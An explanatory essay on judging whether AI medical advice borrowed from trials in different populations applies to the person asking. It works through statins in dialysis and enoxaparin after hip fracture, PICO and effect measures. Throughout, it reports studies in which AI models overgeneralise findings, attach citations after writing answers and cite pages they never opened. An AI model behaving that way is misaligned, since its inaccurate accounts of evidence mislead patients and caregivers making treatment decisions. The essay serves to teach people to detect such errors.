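# Judging when AI advice drawn from a similar but different case can be trusted

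## What it means to borrow an answer from a similar case

A person on dialysis, which filters the blood when the kidneys have failed, asks an AI model whether to take a statin. Doctors prescribe statins to lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks and strokes. The model recommends the drug, citing large trials in which people who took a statin died less often of heart disease than those who did not. The people in those trials had working kidneys. The advice may still be good, but it applies results from one group of people to someone in a different group, and the person asking cannot tell from the answer whether the difference matters.

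Answers like this are common in medicine and elsewhere because people ask about their own circumstances, while researchers study whoever they can enrol. The *source case* is the population and setting in which researchers gathered the evidence, here the trial participants and their clinics. The *target case* is the population and setting the question is about, here people on dialysis in ordinary care. *Borrowed advice* is advice about the target case that rests on evidence from a different source case. It depends on the *transfer*, the inference that what was true in the source case is also true in the target case.

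*Representation of Patients With Chronic Kidney Disease in Clinical Trials* (Colombijn, Idema and colleagues, 2024) records that researchers have also run statin trials in people on dialysis. The question is therefore good practice, because anyone can reason from the source case and then check their conclusion against those trials.

### The parts of the question

Medical researchers split a question about a treatment into four parts: the population, the intervention (the treatment itself), the comparison (what people would get instead) and the outcome. The initials give the name PICO. One real source case for the statin question is the Heart Protection Study, a British trial whose results on deaths appeared in *The effects of cholesterol lowering with simvastatin on cause-specific mortality* (2005). Set beside the question from the person on dialysis, it looks like this:

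| Part | The question | The Heart Protection Study |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults on dialysis | 20,536 UK adults aged about 40 to 80 with vascular disease or diabetes, none with severe kidney disease |
| Intervention | A statin every day | 40 mg of simvastatin every day for about five years |
| Comparison | No statin | Placebo, though 32% of this group were taking a statin by the end of the fifth year |
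| Outcome | Death, heart attack, stroke | Deaths by cause, heart attacks, strokes, cancers |

*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), a guide to one part of the widely used GRADE system for rating medical evidence, calls evidence *direct* if it matches the question in population, intervention, comparison and outcome, and *indirect* if it differs in any of them. It adds that the question has to match the study as the investigators carried it out, which may not be the study they planned. The comparison row shows why. Over the whole trial, an average of 85% of the statin group and 17% of the placebo group took a statin, so the result probably understates the effect of taking the drug compared with never taking it.

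The large mismatch, though, is in the population. If the model had cited a study showing that statins lower cholesterol in people on dialysis, the mismatch would have been in the outcome instead. Cholesterol is a *surrogate outcome*, a measurement that stands in for what people care about, staying alive and well.

PICO has no letter for the setting, which can matter as much as the patients. Dekkers, von Elm and colleagues, in *How to assess the external validity of therapeutic trials*, give the example of spironolactone, a drug that helped people with heart failure in a randomised trial. Dangerously high potassium was much more common in routine care than in the trial, probably because trial doctors saw their patients more often and caught the problem early. That difference in monitoring would have made the trial a poor guide to routine care even if the patients had been identical.

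### What a trial measures

A randomised trial assigns the treatment by chance. With enough people, the two groups start out alike, including in ways nobody measured, so a clear difference at the end is hard to explain by anything but the treatment. The trial-reporting guidance *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes avoiding bias in this way as a key strength of the design.

In the Heart Protection Study, 9.1% of the placebo group died of vascular causes (mostly heart disease and stroke) over about five years, against 7.6% of the statin group. The *relative effect* is the ratio of the two risks, about 0.83, or a reduction of 17%. The *absolute effect* is the difference between them, 1.5 percentage points, or roughly 15 people in every thousand. Both are averages. About 909 of every thousand people on placebo did not die of vascular causes, around 76 of every thousand on the statin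 did, and we cannot tell from the trial which individuals the drug saved.

The 9.1% is the *baseline risk*, meaning how often the outcome occurs without the treatment. The same relative effect helps more people when the baseline risk is higher. If the ratio of 0.83 held in a group where 30% would otherwise die of vascular disease, the statin would save about 50 people in a thousand. In a group with a baseline risk of 1%, it would save fewer than two. People with kidney disease have a high risk of heart disease, so if the ratio held for them too, the statin would appear to help them more than it helped the people in the trial.

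The ratio may not hold if the two cases differ in an *effect modifier*, a characteristic on which the size or direction of an effect depends. The Heart Protection Study investigators looked for several. The relative reduction in vascular deaths was 17% in men and 19% in women, though the figure for women is imprecise, and it was about the same in younger and older participants. Older people gained more in absolute terms because their baseline risk was higher. The investigators could not check kidney failure because the trial did not include people with severe kidney disease.

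A treatment's relative effect may itself depend on baseline risk. *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention* draws on pooled statin trials in people without established heart disease. For each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol, the relative reduction in cardiovascular events was 39% where fewer than 1% of the placebo group had an event each year, but only about 17% where more than 6% did. The absolute benefit was still larger in the high-risk groups, since 17% of six is more than 39% of one. But the groups differed in more than their event rates, so another factor associated with high risk could explain the smaller relative reduction.

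### Three ways the answer can be wrong

The model's advice can be bad because the source study is flawed. For example, people drop out of trials, and *CONSORT 2025* notes that many trials are missing outcomes for more than a tenth of those randomised. If people leave because of how the treatment is going, the comparison between those who remain is skewed. Researchers call freedom from such errors internal validity. A study without it can't support advice to anyone, even its own participants.

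The model may also have misreported a good study. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models tended to *overgeneralise*, stating findings more broadly than the texts did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Three of them did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation as summaries written by people. Those models are old by now and the rates will have changed, but this type of error is still worth knowing about because it hides that the answer was borrowed from a different case. For example, someone on dialysis who reads that "simvastatin reduced vascular deaths in UK adults with vascular disease or diabetes and no severe kidney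 disease" can see that the finding may not apply to them, but they could not tell this from "statins save lives".

A result can also fail to hold for the person asking even though the study was sound and the model reported it correctly. Guyatt and colleagues describe an example from the covid-19 pandemic. Randomised trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variants took over, and in the laboratory the antibodies neutralised them far less well. Although no one had run new trials, the WHO's panel concluded that the drugs were very unlikely to work and recommended strongly against them. The original trials were sound, but their patients had been infected with earlier variants.

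Judging borrowed advice means judging the risk of this last error, a failed transfer. The usual checks do not catch it. A careful reader can follow the model's citation, find a well-run trial, confirm that the model described it fairly, and wrongly conclude that the advice applies to their own case.

### Why nobody can avoid borrowing

Taken literally, a rule of accepting only direct evidence would exclude nearly everything. Dekkers and colleagues point out that new patients always differ from a study's participants, at least in time and place. Formally establishing that a result carries over requires repeating the study in the new population, and there are far too many populations for that. There is also no natural cutoff for how much a patient can differ from the participants. If a trial only included patients up to age 74, few doctors would reject its result for a patient of 76, and the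 same reasoning then applies to a patient of 77.

The gap between trial participants and ordinary patients is also wide. He, Morales and Guthrie (2020), in *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions*, gathered studies that had checked the entry rules of 305 trials against real groups of patients. The median trial would have excluded 77.1% of people with the condition it was meant to treat. The figure was 85.9% for cholesterol-lowering drugs in people without existing heart disease, and 96.0% for asthma. Some of the comparisons were weak, but the average was still about 60% in the more reliable ones. The result was a little more encouraging in a more recent study, *Most of moderate to severe ulcerative colitis patients in academic clinical practice*, where 42.7% of patients with that bowel disease qualified for at least one trial.

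Statin trials have typically left out people with significantly impaired kidneys, according to *Pravastatin and cardiovascular outcomes stratified by baseline eGFR*. Colombijn and colleagues reviewed 1,194 trials of drugs for preventing heart disease and found that 74% excluded at least some people with kidney disease. Safety explains only part of this, since 63% of the trials did so even when the drug needed no change of dose for weak kidneys. Just 15 trials reported results for people on dialysis. *Charting the future of cardiorenal medicine* notes that doctors therefore have to extrapolate from healthier people.

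Asking the model to stick to official guidelines does not solve the problem, because guidelines also rely on evidence from similar but different cases. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *External validity limitations of randomized trials cited in adult critical care*, examined 33 intensive-care guidelines and the trials they cite. About 30% of the trial citations were to trials that excluded pregnant women, and about 14% were to trials that excluded people with impaired kidneys. A doctor who follows such a guideline for a pregnant patient may unknowingly be applying results from patients who were not pregnant.

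Refusing indirect evidence can also be a mistake. Guyatt and colleagues complain that guideline panels sometimes declare that there is no evidence for a treatment in children when there is plenty from adults, and they hold that even very uncertain evidence is a better basis for a decision than none. Indirect evidence can even be better than direct evidence, as in their example of people on dialysis who need a new heart valve. Mechanical valves, unlike tissue valves, require long-term blood thinners, so the risk of bleeding matters to the choice. Observational studies in dialysis patients gave only very uncertain evidence about that risk. Five randomised trials in other groups showed about three times the rate of bleeding with the blood thinner warfarin. The reviewers lowered their confidence in that figure because the patients were different, but still had moderate confidence that it applied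 to dialysis patients. But Guyatt and colleagues also cite the early enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine against covid-19, which rested on indirect evidence and was misguided.

Holding back can also harm patients. In *Renalism* (2004), a study of older Americans who had had a heart attack, doctors sent 25.2% of those with kidney disease for coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, compared with 46.8% of the others, although the test was appropriate for a similar share of both groups by published criteria. Doctors probably worried that the dye used in the test would further damage the kidneys. Among the kidney patients for whom the test was appropriate, the odds of death were about 40% lower in those who had it. This was not a randomised comparison, and doctors may have picked the healthier patients, so the true benefit is probably smaller. Still, a decision to withhold care because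 a patient is different needs reasons as much as a prescription does.

### Why a list of similarities is not enough

Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning for a long time under the name of argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives its classical form in three lines, which fit the statin question as follows:

1. Trial participants and people on dialysis are alike in certain known respects. (Many in both groups have diabetes or diseased arteries.)
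2. Among trial participants, a statin reduced vascular deaths.
3. Therefore a statin reduces vascular deaths among people on dialysis.

An argument from a similar case does not establish its conclusion with certainty, and what makes some of these arguments strong and others worthless is an open question. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill answered that every resemblance adds a little support unless it is known to be irrelevant. On this view, one judges the argument by weighing the similarities against the differences.

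Counting similarities fails because most of them fall under Mill's exception. Two groups of people share endless features, most of which have nothing to do with statins. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but they are weak evidence that anything lives there.

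An extra similarity between two cases can even weaken the argument from one to the other. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica has more in common with present-day Mars, which is freezing, than with the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But its microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars, because cold makes life less likely.

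In 1966, Mary Hesse replaced the count of shared features with conditions on causes. The shared features must be causally connected to the feature being carried over in the source, and nothing essential to that connection can be known to be missing in the target. Critics found this slightly too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and guessed correctly that metal points would also attract lightning, though he had no causal account linking the twelve properties to this one. But Franklin concluded only that the idea should be tested: "Let the experiment be made." Similarly, a resemblance can be strong enough to justify a drug trial but too weak to justify taking the drug.

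Paul Bartha's 2010 version loosens Hesse's idea so that it also covers mathematics and statistical evidence. It requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the result, and reason to think that the same kind of connection could exist in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. In the statin example, the diabetes and the diseased arteries count only to the extent that they are part of how the drug prevented deaths in the trial. A single difference can outweigh them all if it breaks that connection. Kidney failure might do so, according to Colombijn and colleagues, because as the kidneys fail, patients' heart disease shifts towards kinds that the usual drugs may not affect.

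No general rule determines which connections will hold, so each case has to be judged separately. The first steps are to find out what the model's answer depends on, set a presumption based on how similar transfers have turned out, and look for differences that could make this one fail. The next steps are to test the transfer formally, rate the evidence, and compare the case with past ones. The last step is to decide whether to act.

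## Finding out whether an AI's answer is borrowed

A model can answer a question about people on dialysis from trials that excluded them, and never mention it. To find out, the person asking has to work out the source case and compare it with their own. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the target PICO and the setting. Doing this before studying the answer keeps the question from drifting towards whatever the answer happens to cover.
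2. Ask the model which studies its answer rests on, whom they enrolled and whom they excluded. Ask too whether any study enrolled people like those in the question.
3. Open the studies. An abstract usually gives the population in a few words, and the methods section gives the full entry rules.
4. Write down the source PICO from the study itself, ignoring the model's description of it.
5. Compare the two line by line and mark every mismatch, including any that look harmless.

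Suppose an 82-year-old woman has broken her hip, and her son asks an AI model whether she can take aspirin after the operation instead of injections of enoxaparin, a blood thinner. The model advises against it, citing a trial as evidence that enoxaparin is better than aspirin at preventing blood clots after hip surgery. When the son asks who was in the trial, the model answers that the patients were having a hip or knee replaced. He then reads in the abstract that they had osteoarthritis, the gradual wearing of a joint, so their operations were planned. The model's description had made the trial seem close enough to his mother's case, since surgeons often treat a broken hip by replacing part or all of the joint.

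| Part | The son's question | The trial's main finding | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | A woman of 82 with a broken hip | Patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis | No |
| Intervention | Aspirin | Aspirin | Yes, if the dose and duration agree |
| Comparison | Enoxaparin | Enoxaparin | Yes, on the same condition |
| Outcome | Clots, bleeding, death | Clots causing symptoms within 90 days | Partly: he must look up bleeding and death |

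The son now knows that the advice is borrowed, but he can't tell whether it is bad until he knows whether a broken hip changes how the two drugs compare. If the model can cite a trial in people with broken hips, he should repeat the comparison with that trial, and he may not need borrowed advice at all.

### How the source case drops out of the answer

The exchange is invented, but the trial is real. Peters and Chin-Yee print a sentence from the trial's abstract next to a summary by the model LLaMA 3.3, in which enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" in preventing clots after these operations. The summary omits the restriction to osteoarthritis and the 90 days. It also turns a report of what happened to some patients into a general rule about what the drug does. If a citation to the trial follows the summary, the reader will naturally assume that the trial established that rule.

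To measure how often models make changes like these, Peters and Chin-Yee took the 4,900 summaries and the originals, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading medical and science journals, and coded their conclusions for three kinds of generalisation:

- A *generic* describes a whole category without indicating how many of its members the claim covers, as in "parental warmth is protective".
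- A present-tense claim extends a result beyond the sample in which the researchers observed it.
- An action-guiding claim turns a finding into a recommendation, for example from "patients benefit from this therapy" to "doctors should recommend it".

The most common change was from a quantified statement to a generic one. Overall, the odds of containing a generalised conclusion were twice as high for the models' summaries of abstracts as for the abstracts themselves. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with experts' summaries of the same articles, written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for other experts. The expert summaries generalised about as little as the articles did, and the models' odds of generalising were nearly five times the experts' (4.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.06 to 7.70). That comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o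 and DeepSeek, and a university press office might have generalised more than these experts did.

The models differed greatly. The figures below show how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion, for the six models given both a plain request and one telling them not to introduce inaccuracies. Of the original abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
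|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made results worse for every model here except Claude. Across the whole study, it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90). Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively suggest that this resembles what happens when someone tries not to think of a pink elephant. A simpler explanation is that the request didn't mention scope, so nothing in it connected accuracy with keeping the words "for osteoarthritis".

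These counts do not measure how often a summary lost its population. Peters and Chin-Yee's examples of overgeneralisation include a DeepSeek summary of a study of weight-loss surgery and cancer. It still specified adults with obesity, but it counted because it changed "was associated" to "is associated". Other summaries keep the population but omit other details. A trial in young people with type 2 diabetes found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar in this group, omitting the placebo comparison, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index. A parent hoping the drug would help a teenager lose weight would need that last detail.

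Peters and Chin-Yee chose four of their models in early 2024 and tested the other six in March 2025. The closest thing to a retest on models from 2026 is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had seven systems write research reports with citations, extracted the main conclusions, and used another model to score how far each conclusion went beyond the documents the report cited. About a quarter of conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went materially too far, compared with around half for Claude Opus 5.5 and about nine in ten for Gemini Deep Research. One recurring pattern was what they call scope expansion, in which a result from one set-up is presented as a general conclusion.

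These rates are probably somewhat too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scoring model's findings that a conclusion was materially overstated. They also cover every kind of overstatement, so comparing them with the 2025 figures can't show whether models have improved. But the problem clearly persists in models newer than those in which Peters and Chin-Yee found it.

### How people and models read what is left

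Dropping a restriction does more harm the more broadly people read the sentence without it. For *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, again including Chin-Yee, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each person saw some conclusions as generics, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", some in the past tense and some with a hedge such as "might". They rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

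Biomedical researchers read the generics most narrowly, about half a point below laypeople, and psychologists were about a third of a point below. Both models read them more broadly than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by a quarter of a point and DeepSeek by half a point. These gaps are modest on a five-point scale, but they all make it more likely that a finding will be applied too broadly. A researcher may write "statins reduce cardiovascular events" with the trial's participants in mind. A model then processes the sentence as a claim about nearly everyone and passes it to a reader who is inclined to take it more broadly than the researcher meant.

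Wording changed the ratings too. Averaged over all groups, the past tense made conclusions seem about a third of a point less broad and slightly more credible. It also slightly lowered the rated likelihood of reading more about the finding, sharing it or using it. The past tense narrowed experts' readings more than laypeople's, and the models' readings less. When the researchers asked how best to report a finding, 64% of people chose "this study suggests that" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often giving the reason that it was clearer for non-experts. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched people's.

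Anyone can undo some of this by rewriting the model's claim as a sentence about the participants. For example, "Enoxaparin prevents more clots than aspirin" becomes "among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, those who received enoxaparin had fewer clots within 90 days than those who received aspirin". If the model's answer doesn't include enough information to write that sentence, the source case is missing, and the next step is to find it.

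### Why the model's list of sources is not enough

The studies a model lists may have little to do with how it arrived at its answer, even if it describes whom they enrolled. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, studied systems that retrieve documents and cite them. On questions based on Wikipedia, the model added about one citation in seven after writing its answer, attaching a passage that looked close enough. Training the model with rewards for correct answers did not reduce the rate. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose source the model actually used. A reader cannot tell whether a citation is faithful without examining the model's internal computation.

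The son can judge the advice without knowing how the model arrived at it. He needs to know whether any evidence supports it for his mother, and a study the model found afterwards can provide that evidence as well as one it used from the start. But he cannot assume that the list is complete, or infer from it that the model took account of who was in the trials.

He also cannot assume that the model has read them. Singha Roy and colleagues checked whether two of the systems had opened the pages they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 2%. Luna worked almost entirely from search snippets, typically under 600 characters long. A snippet may well include a trial's main result but leave out its entry rules.

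A working link is also weak evidence that a source supports an AI's claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the links cited by 14 models worked, whether the pages were on topic, and whether they supported the specific claims. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. The test was strict, because it counted a claim as unsupported if the evaluator was uncertain. Still, someone who opens a link and sees only that the paper is about enoxaparin hasn't checked whether it supports the claim.

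When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. A long list of references is therefore no sign that an answer is better supported than one with a short list.

### How to word the check

Reading every source in full is slow, so many people will want a model to do some of the checking. The result depends heavily on what they ask it.

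*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this purpose called ForceBench. Each item pairs a passage with two claims that cite it. The first stays within what the passage supports, and the second is identical except that it goes further in one respect. It might turn an association into a cause, a possibility into a certainty, an old figure into a current one or a range into an exact number. The most relevant change here is in scope, where the second claim extends a finding about a limited group to a broader one. For example, one passage reports a trial of two drugs for status epilepticus, a dangerously prolonged seizure, in children. The supported claim is that levetiracetam was not superior to phenytoin as a second-line drug *in children* with the convulsive form. The stretched claim extends this to patients with the condition in general.

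Because the passage stays the same, a competent checker should always give the stretched claim a lower score. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash on 198 such pairs. When asked whether the passage supported the claim, the models failed to score the stretched claim lower in 47.2% of cases. When asked whether the claim went beyond what the passage warranted, they failed in 24.5%.

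The second prompt listed the five ways a claim can be too strong, so it might have worked by giving the models hints. Wang and colleagues tested this with a prompt that left out the list and asked only whether the passage licensed the claim exactly as worded. The failure rate was again 24.5%. With a checklist of irrelevant items, such as fluency and the authority of the source, the failure rate was 50.9%, no better than with the ordinary prompt. So the improvement came from asking about strength. "Support" is a loose word, and a trial in children does support a claim about patients in general, because it is some evidence for it.

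The difference between the two ways of asking carries over to everyday use, but these percentages do not show how often models miss an overstatement there. Wang and colleagues picked passages with clear limits that a claim could overstep, and they counted ties and unusable replies as failures.

It also helps to check one source at a time. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked recent models whether particular research questions had already been studied. The models often described a paper as answering the question, or as differing from it in only one core part, such as the setting, the method or the outcome. For questions that Zyskind had deliberately moved further from the published work, three models made 138 such claims that were wrong. These mistakes hide borrowing because they present a study of a related question as a study of the one asked. When the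 same models then checked each paper separately, usually with its full text, they rejected 120 of the 138 wrong claims. They also kept 230 of 245 correct claims about closer questions, so they were not simply rejecting most claims. Most of the questions concerned machine learning, so the numbers may differ in medicine, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the three models, was also the grader that decided which claims were wrong.

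Instructions work better when the model has the full text. Singha Roy and colleagues asked models to match the strength of their conclusions to the evidence. The instruction alone lowered the share of materially overstated conclusions from 29% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 61% to 44% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the models also had the full documents, the shares fell to 12% and 25%. In the earlier study by Peters and Chin-Yee, the models had the text too, but asking for accuracy backfired. Newer models or a more specific instruction could explain the difference.

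Put together, these findings suggest opening a new conversation, pasting in the full text of one study along with the advice, and asking something like this:

> Who did this study enrol, and who did it exclude? State its main result in the past tense, naming the people enrolled, the treatment, the comparison, the outcome and the length of follow-up. What is the strongest claim this study supports on its own? Does the advice below go further, and if so, how?

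This wording doesn't cover whether the difference matters, and how well a model can judge that is a separate question. The wording also combines lessons from separate experiments, so its own error rate is unknown. Anyone acting on the answer should at least read the study's own description of its participants, which is rarely longer than a paragraph.

### When the broad statement is right

These checks assume that a claim should not go further than its source, which can fairly be disputed. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as an overgeneralisation if it was broader than the original text, whether or not it was true. ForceBench's annotators were told to ignore anything they knew from elsewhere. A model could therefore do badly on both tests by drawing on more evidence than the one source contains. For example, "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is broader than any single trial,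 but many trials support it.

Peters and colleagues accept part of this in the published version of *Generics in science communication*. They allow that the models' broad readings may sometimes be appropriate, since DeepSeek's explanations of its ratings often cited related findings or scientific consensus. Leading medical journals also commonly prefer the past tense, so authors may report a result narrowly even when they and most of their colleagues expect it to hold widely.

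The objection is right that the figures don't measure how often models give bad advice, and that a mismatch in the table doesn't prove the advice wrong. But this does not excuse the citation. If the broad claim is justified and the cited study can't justify it, other evidence must, and the person asking is entitled to see it. A generic claim can also be true despite exceptions. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" can be true even if someone on dialysis is an exception, and that person wanted to know whether they were one.

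So when there is a mismatch, it is useful to ask the model what else supports the advice. It might cite trials from several other kinds of surgery. The son then has more source cases to write down, and some may be closer to his mother's. Or it might offer only the osteoarthritis trial and an argument that clots form in much the same way after any hip operation. The advice then depends on that argument, so he has to test it.

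## Setting a starting presumption from how past transfers have gone

The son has found one clear mismatch between the patients in the trial, who had planned operations, and his mother, who broke her hip. Researchers have studied few such differences directly, so before he looks into whether this one matters, he should decide what to believe if he finds no evidence either way. In that case, he will have reason to follow the advice only if he started by presuming that trial results carry over.

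### The dispute over the default

David Sackett, one of the founders of evidence-based medicine, taught doctors to ask whether their patient was so different from those in a study that its results didn't apply. The presumption is that the results apply, so a doctor who finds no compelling reason against this applies the trial's relative effect to the patient. The GRADE system includes a similar presumption about differences in population.

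The biostatistician Frank Harrell defends this default in *Randomized Clinical Trials Do Not Mimic Clinical Practice, Thank Goodness* (2017). Trial participants are volunteers who represent no particular population, so a trial may be a poor guide to how many ordinary patients will fall ill. But it is designed to compare treatments in similar people, and Harrell calls the relative effect "surprisingly transportable", even to very different patients. The main evidence is that when trials break down their results by age, sex, severity and so on, the relative benefit usually looks much the same in every group. Harrell found no differences when he analysed trials large enough to test for them.

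Philosophers of medicine who reject this default call it *simple extrapolation*. They object that nothing in mathematics or biology makes a relative effect constant. A treatment may help some people, do nothing for others and harm a few, so the overall relative effect depends on the proportion of each. Even Sackett's textbook, in its first edition (1997), called a constant relative risk "a big assumption".

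The critics also object that using the default means treating ignorance as evidence. Finding no reason against a transfer supports it only if someone has looked in a way that would probably have found one. Often nobody has looked for reasons against a transfer to people whom trials exclude.

The default also sets the same bar whatever the stakes. Suppose a drug prevents 12 heart attacks per thousand people and causes 10 equally serious bleeds. If there is a 20% chance that the benefit doesn't carry over but the bleeding does, the drug prevents 9.6 heart attacks on average, fewer than the 10 bleeds it causes, so it is expected to do more harm than good. The 20% chance is enough to reverse the decision, even though few doctors would call it a compelling reason against the transfer.

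The two sides disagree most about what the subgroup results prove. Harrell points out that measuring a difference between two groups as precisely as the overall effect takes at least four times as many people. Harrell therefore favors assuming that the effect is the same across groups, since separate estimates from too little data would often be further off. A critic can reply that trials with too few people would miss many real differences.

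One trial that finds no difference between groups proves little, though a consistent pattern across many trials is harder to dismiss. But all these comparisons are between people the trials enrolled, so they support the default for someone who resembles one of those groups and are much weaker evidence about someone the trials excluded.

Harrell similarly argues that a relative treatment effect is more likely to carry over from a trial if the new patients differ from the trial's patients in degree, for example by being younger or having more severe disease. The effect may not carry over if the cause or structure of their disease differs in a way the trial did not record, or if an effect modifier that the analysis ignored is much more common among them.

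### What exactly carries over

"The result carries over" can mean several things that lead to different predictions. Suppose a treatment cuts the risk of a heart attack from 20% to 15% in the source case, and the baseline risk in the target case is 60%.

| What stays the same | Value in the source | Predicted risk with treatment in the target | Heart attacks prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
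| Risk ratio | 15% ÷ 20% = 0.75 | 45% | 150 |
| Odds ratio | 0.176 ÷ 0.25 = 0.706 | 51.4% | 86 |
| Risk difference | 5 percentage points | 55% | 50 |

The *odds* of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the source, the odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 without treatment and 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 0.176 with it, so the odds ratio is 0.706. In the target, the untreated odds are 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5. Multiplying these by 0.706 gives treated odds of 1.059, which is a risk of 1.059 ÷ 2.059, or 51.4%.

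All three predictions are consistent with the trial, so we can't use it to determine which is right. That depends on who benefits from the treatment. Suppose the treatment harms nobody. Of every 100 people in the source, 15 have a heart attack with or without treatment, five have one only if untreated, and 80 don't have one either way. The risk ratio stays the same in the target if the treatment again prevents a quarter of the heart attacks, which is 15 of 60. The risk difference stays the same if it again prevents only five.

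The first could happen if heart attacks have the same causes in the target as in the source but are more common. The second could happen if the extra heart attacks come from a cause that the treatment doesn't affect. This may be true of people on dialysis. If so, their high baseline risk makes a statin look more useful than it is.

The risk ratio also depends on which outcome we count. In the source, the share of people *without* a heart attack rises from 80% to 85%, a ratio of 1.0625. If that ratio carries over, the share in the target rises from 40% to 42.5%, which leaves a heart attack risk of 57.5%. If the ratio for people who have a heart attack carries over instead, the risk is 45%. The odds ratio gives 51.4% whichever outcome we count.

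Applying a risk ratio to patients with a higher baseline risk can predict a risk above 100%. If a drug raises the risk of a side effect from 20% to 30%, the risk ratio is 1.5, and applying it to a baseline of 70% gives a risk of 105%. Applying the odds ratio instead gives 80%. Harrell prefers odds ratios partly because the same one can apply to every patient without producing an impossible result. Whether the odds ratio is actually constant across patients still depends on the treatment.

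The odds ratio also has a drawback, because it can change when we combine groups even when it is the same in each. Suppose a treatment cuts the risk from 80% to 50% in half the patients and from 20% to about 6% in the rest. The odds ratio is 0.25 in each half. In everyone together, the risk falls from 50% to 28%, and the odds ratio is 0.39. The treatment looks weaker only because we mixed the two halves. Harrell therefore recommends carrying over an odds ratio adjusted for the patients' characteristics, though only a minority of trials make that adjustment in their main analysis.

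For rare outcomes, the choice between the two ratios hardly matters. At a baseline risk of 2%, the risk ratio of 0.75 implies 5 fewer heart attacks per thousand people, and the odds ratio implies about 6 fewer. The risk difference can't carry over, because subtracting 5 percentage points from 2% gives a negative risk.

At a baseline risk of 20%, the same risk ratio means 50 fewer heart attacks per thousand people. A doctor would have to treat 20 people to prevent one heart attack at this baseline and 200 at the lower one. An AI answer of "25% fewer heart attacks" is equally true of both groups, but a side effect that is as serious as a heart attack and affects one person in a hundred would be small compared with the benefit in the first group and would outweigh it in the second.

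The sensible starting point is therefore to apply the relative effect from the source case to a baseline risk from the target case. If the risk ratio and the odds ratio give very different predictions, keeping both as a range is better than picking one. The baseline has to come from people like the one asking, because baseline risk often differs even when the treatment and the disease are the same. *Comparison of nuisance parameters in pediatric versus adult randomized trials* reports that, across 135 meta-analyses, the outcome occurred on average about 10% less often in control groups in children's trials than in adults' trials.

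### When a trial says that some patients respond differently

If relative effects often varied between patients, trials' claims of such variation should often hold up when retested. *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* covers 64 trials whose abstracts made 117 claims that a treatment worked differently in some group. Only 46 passed an interaction test, which checks whether the gap between groups is larger than chance would easily produce. Researchers had properly retested just five of those 46, and none held up.

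A claim counted as confirmed only if the difference was statistically significant again, which is a hard standard to meet because interaction tests need so many patients. Some of the five differences may be real but smaller than first reported. Five is also a very small sample. Even if 40% of such claims were true and easy to confirm, five in a row would fail about 8% of the time. These claims were also an unusual set, since investigators tend to put the most striking differences in the abstract, and those are the most likely to shrink when tested again.

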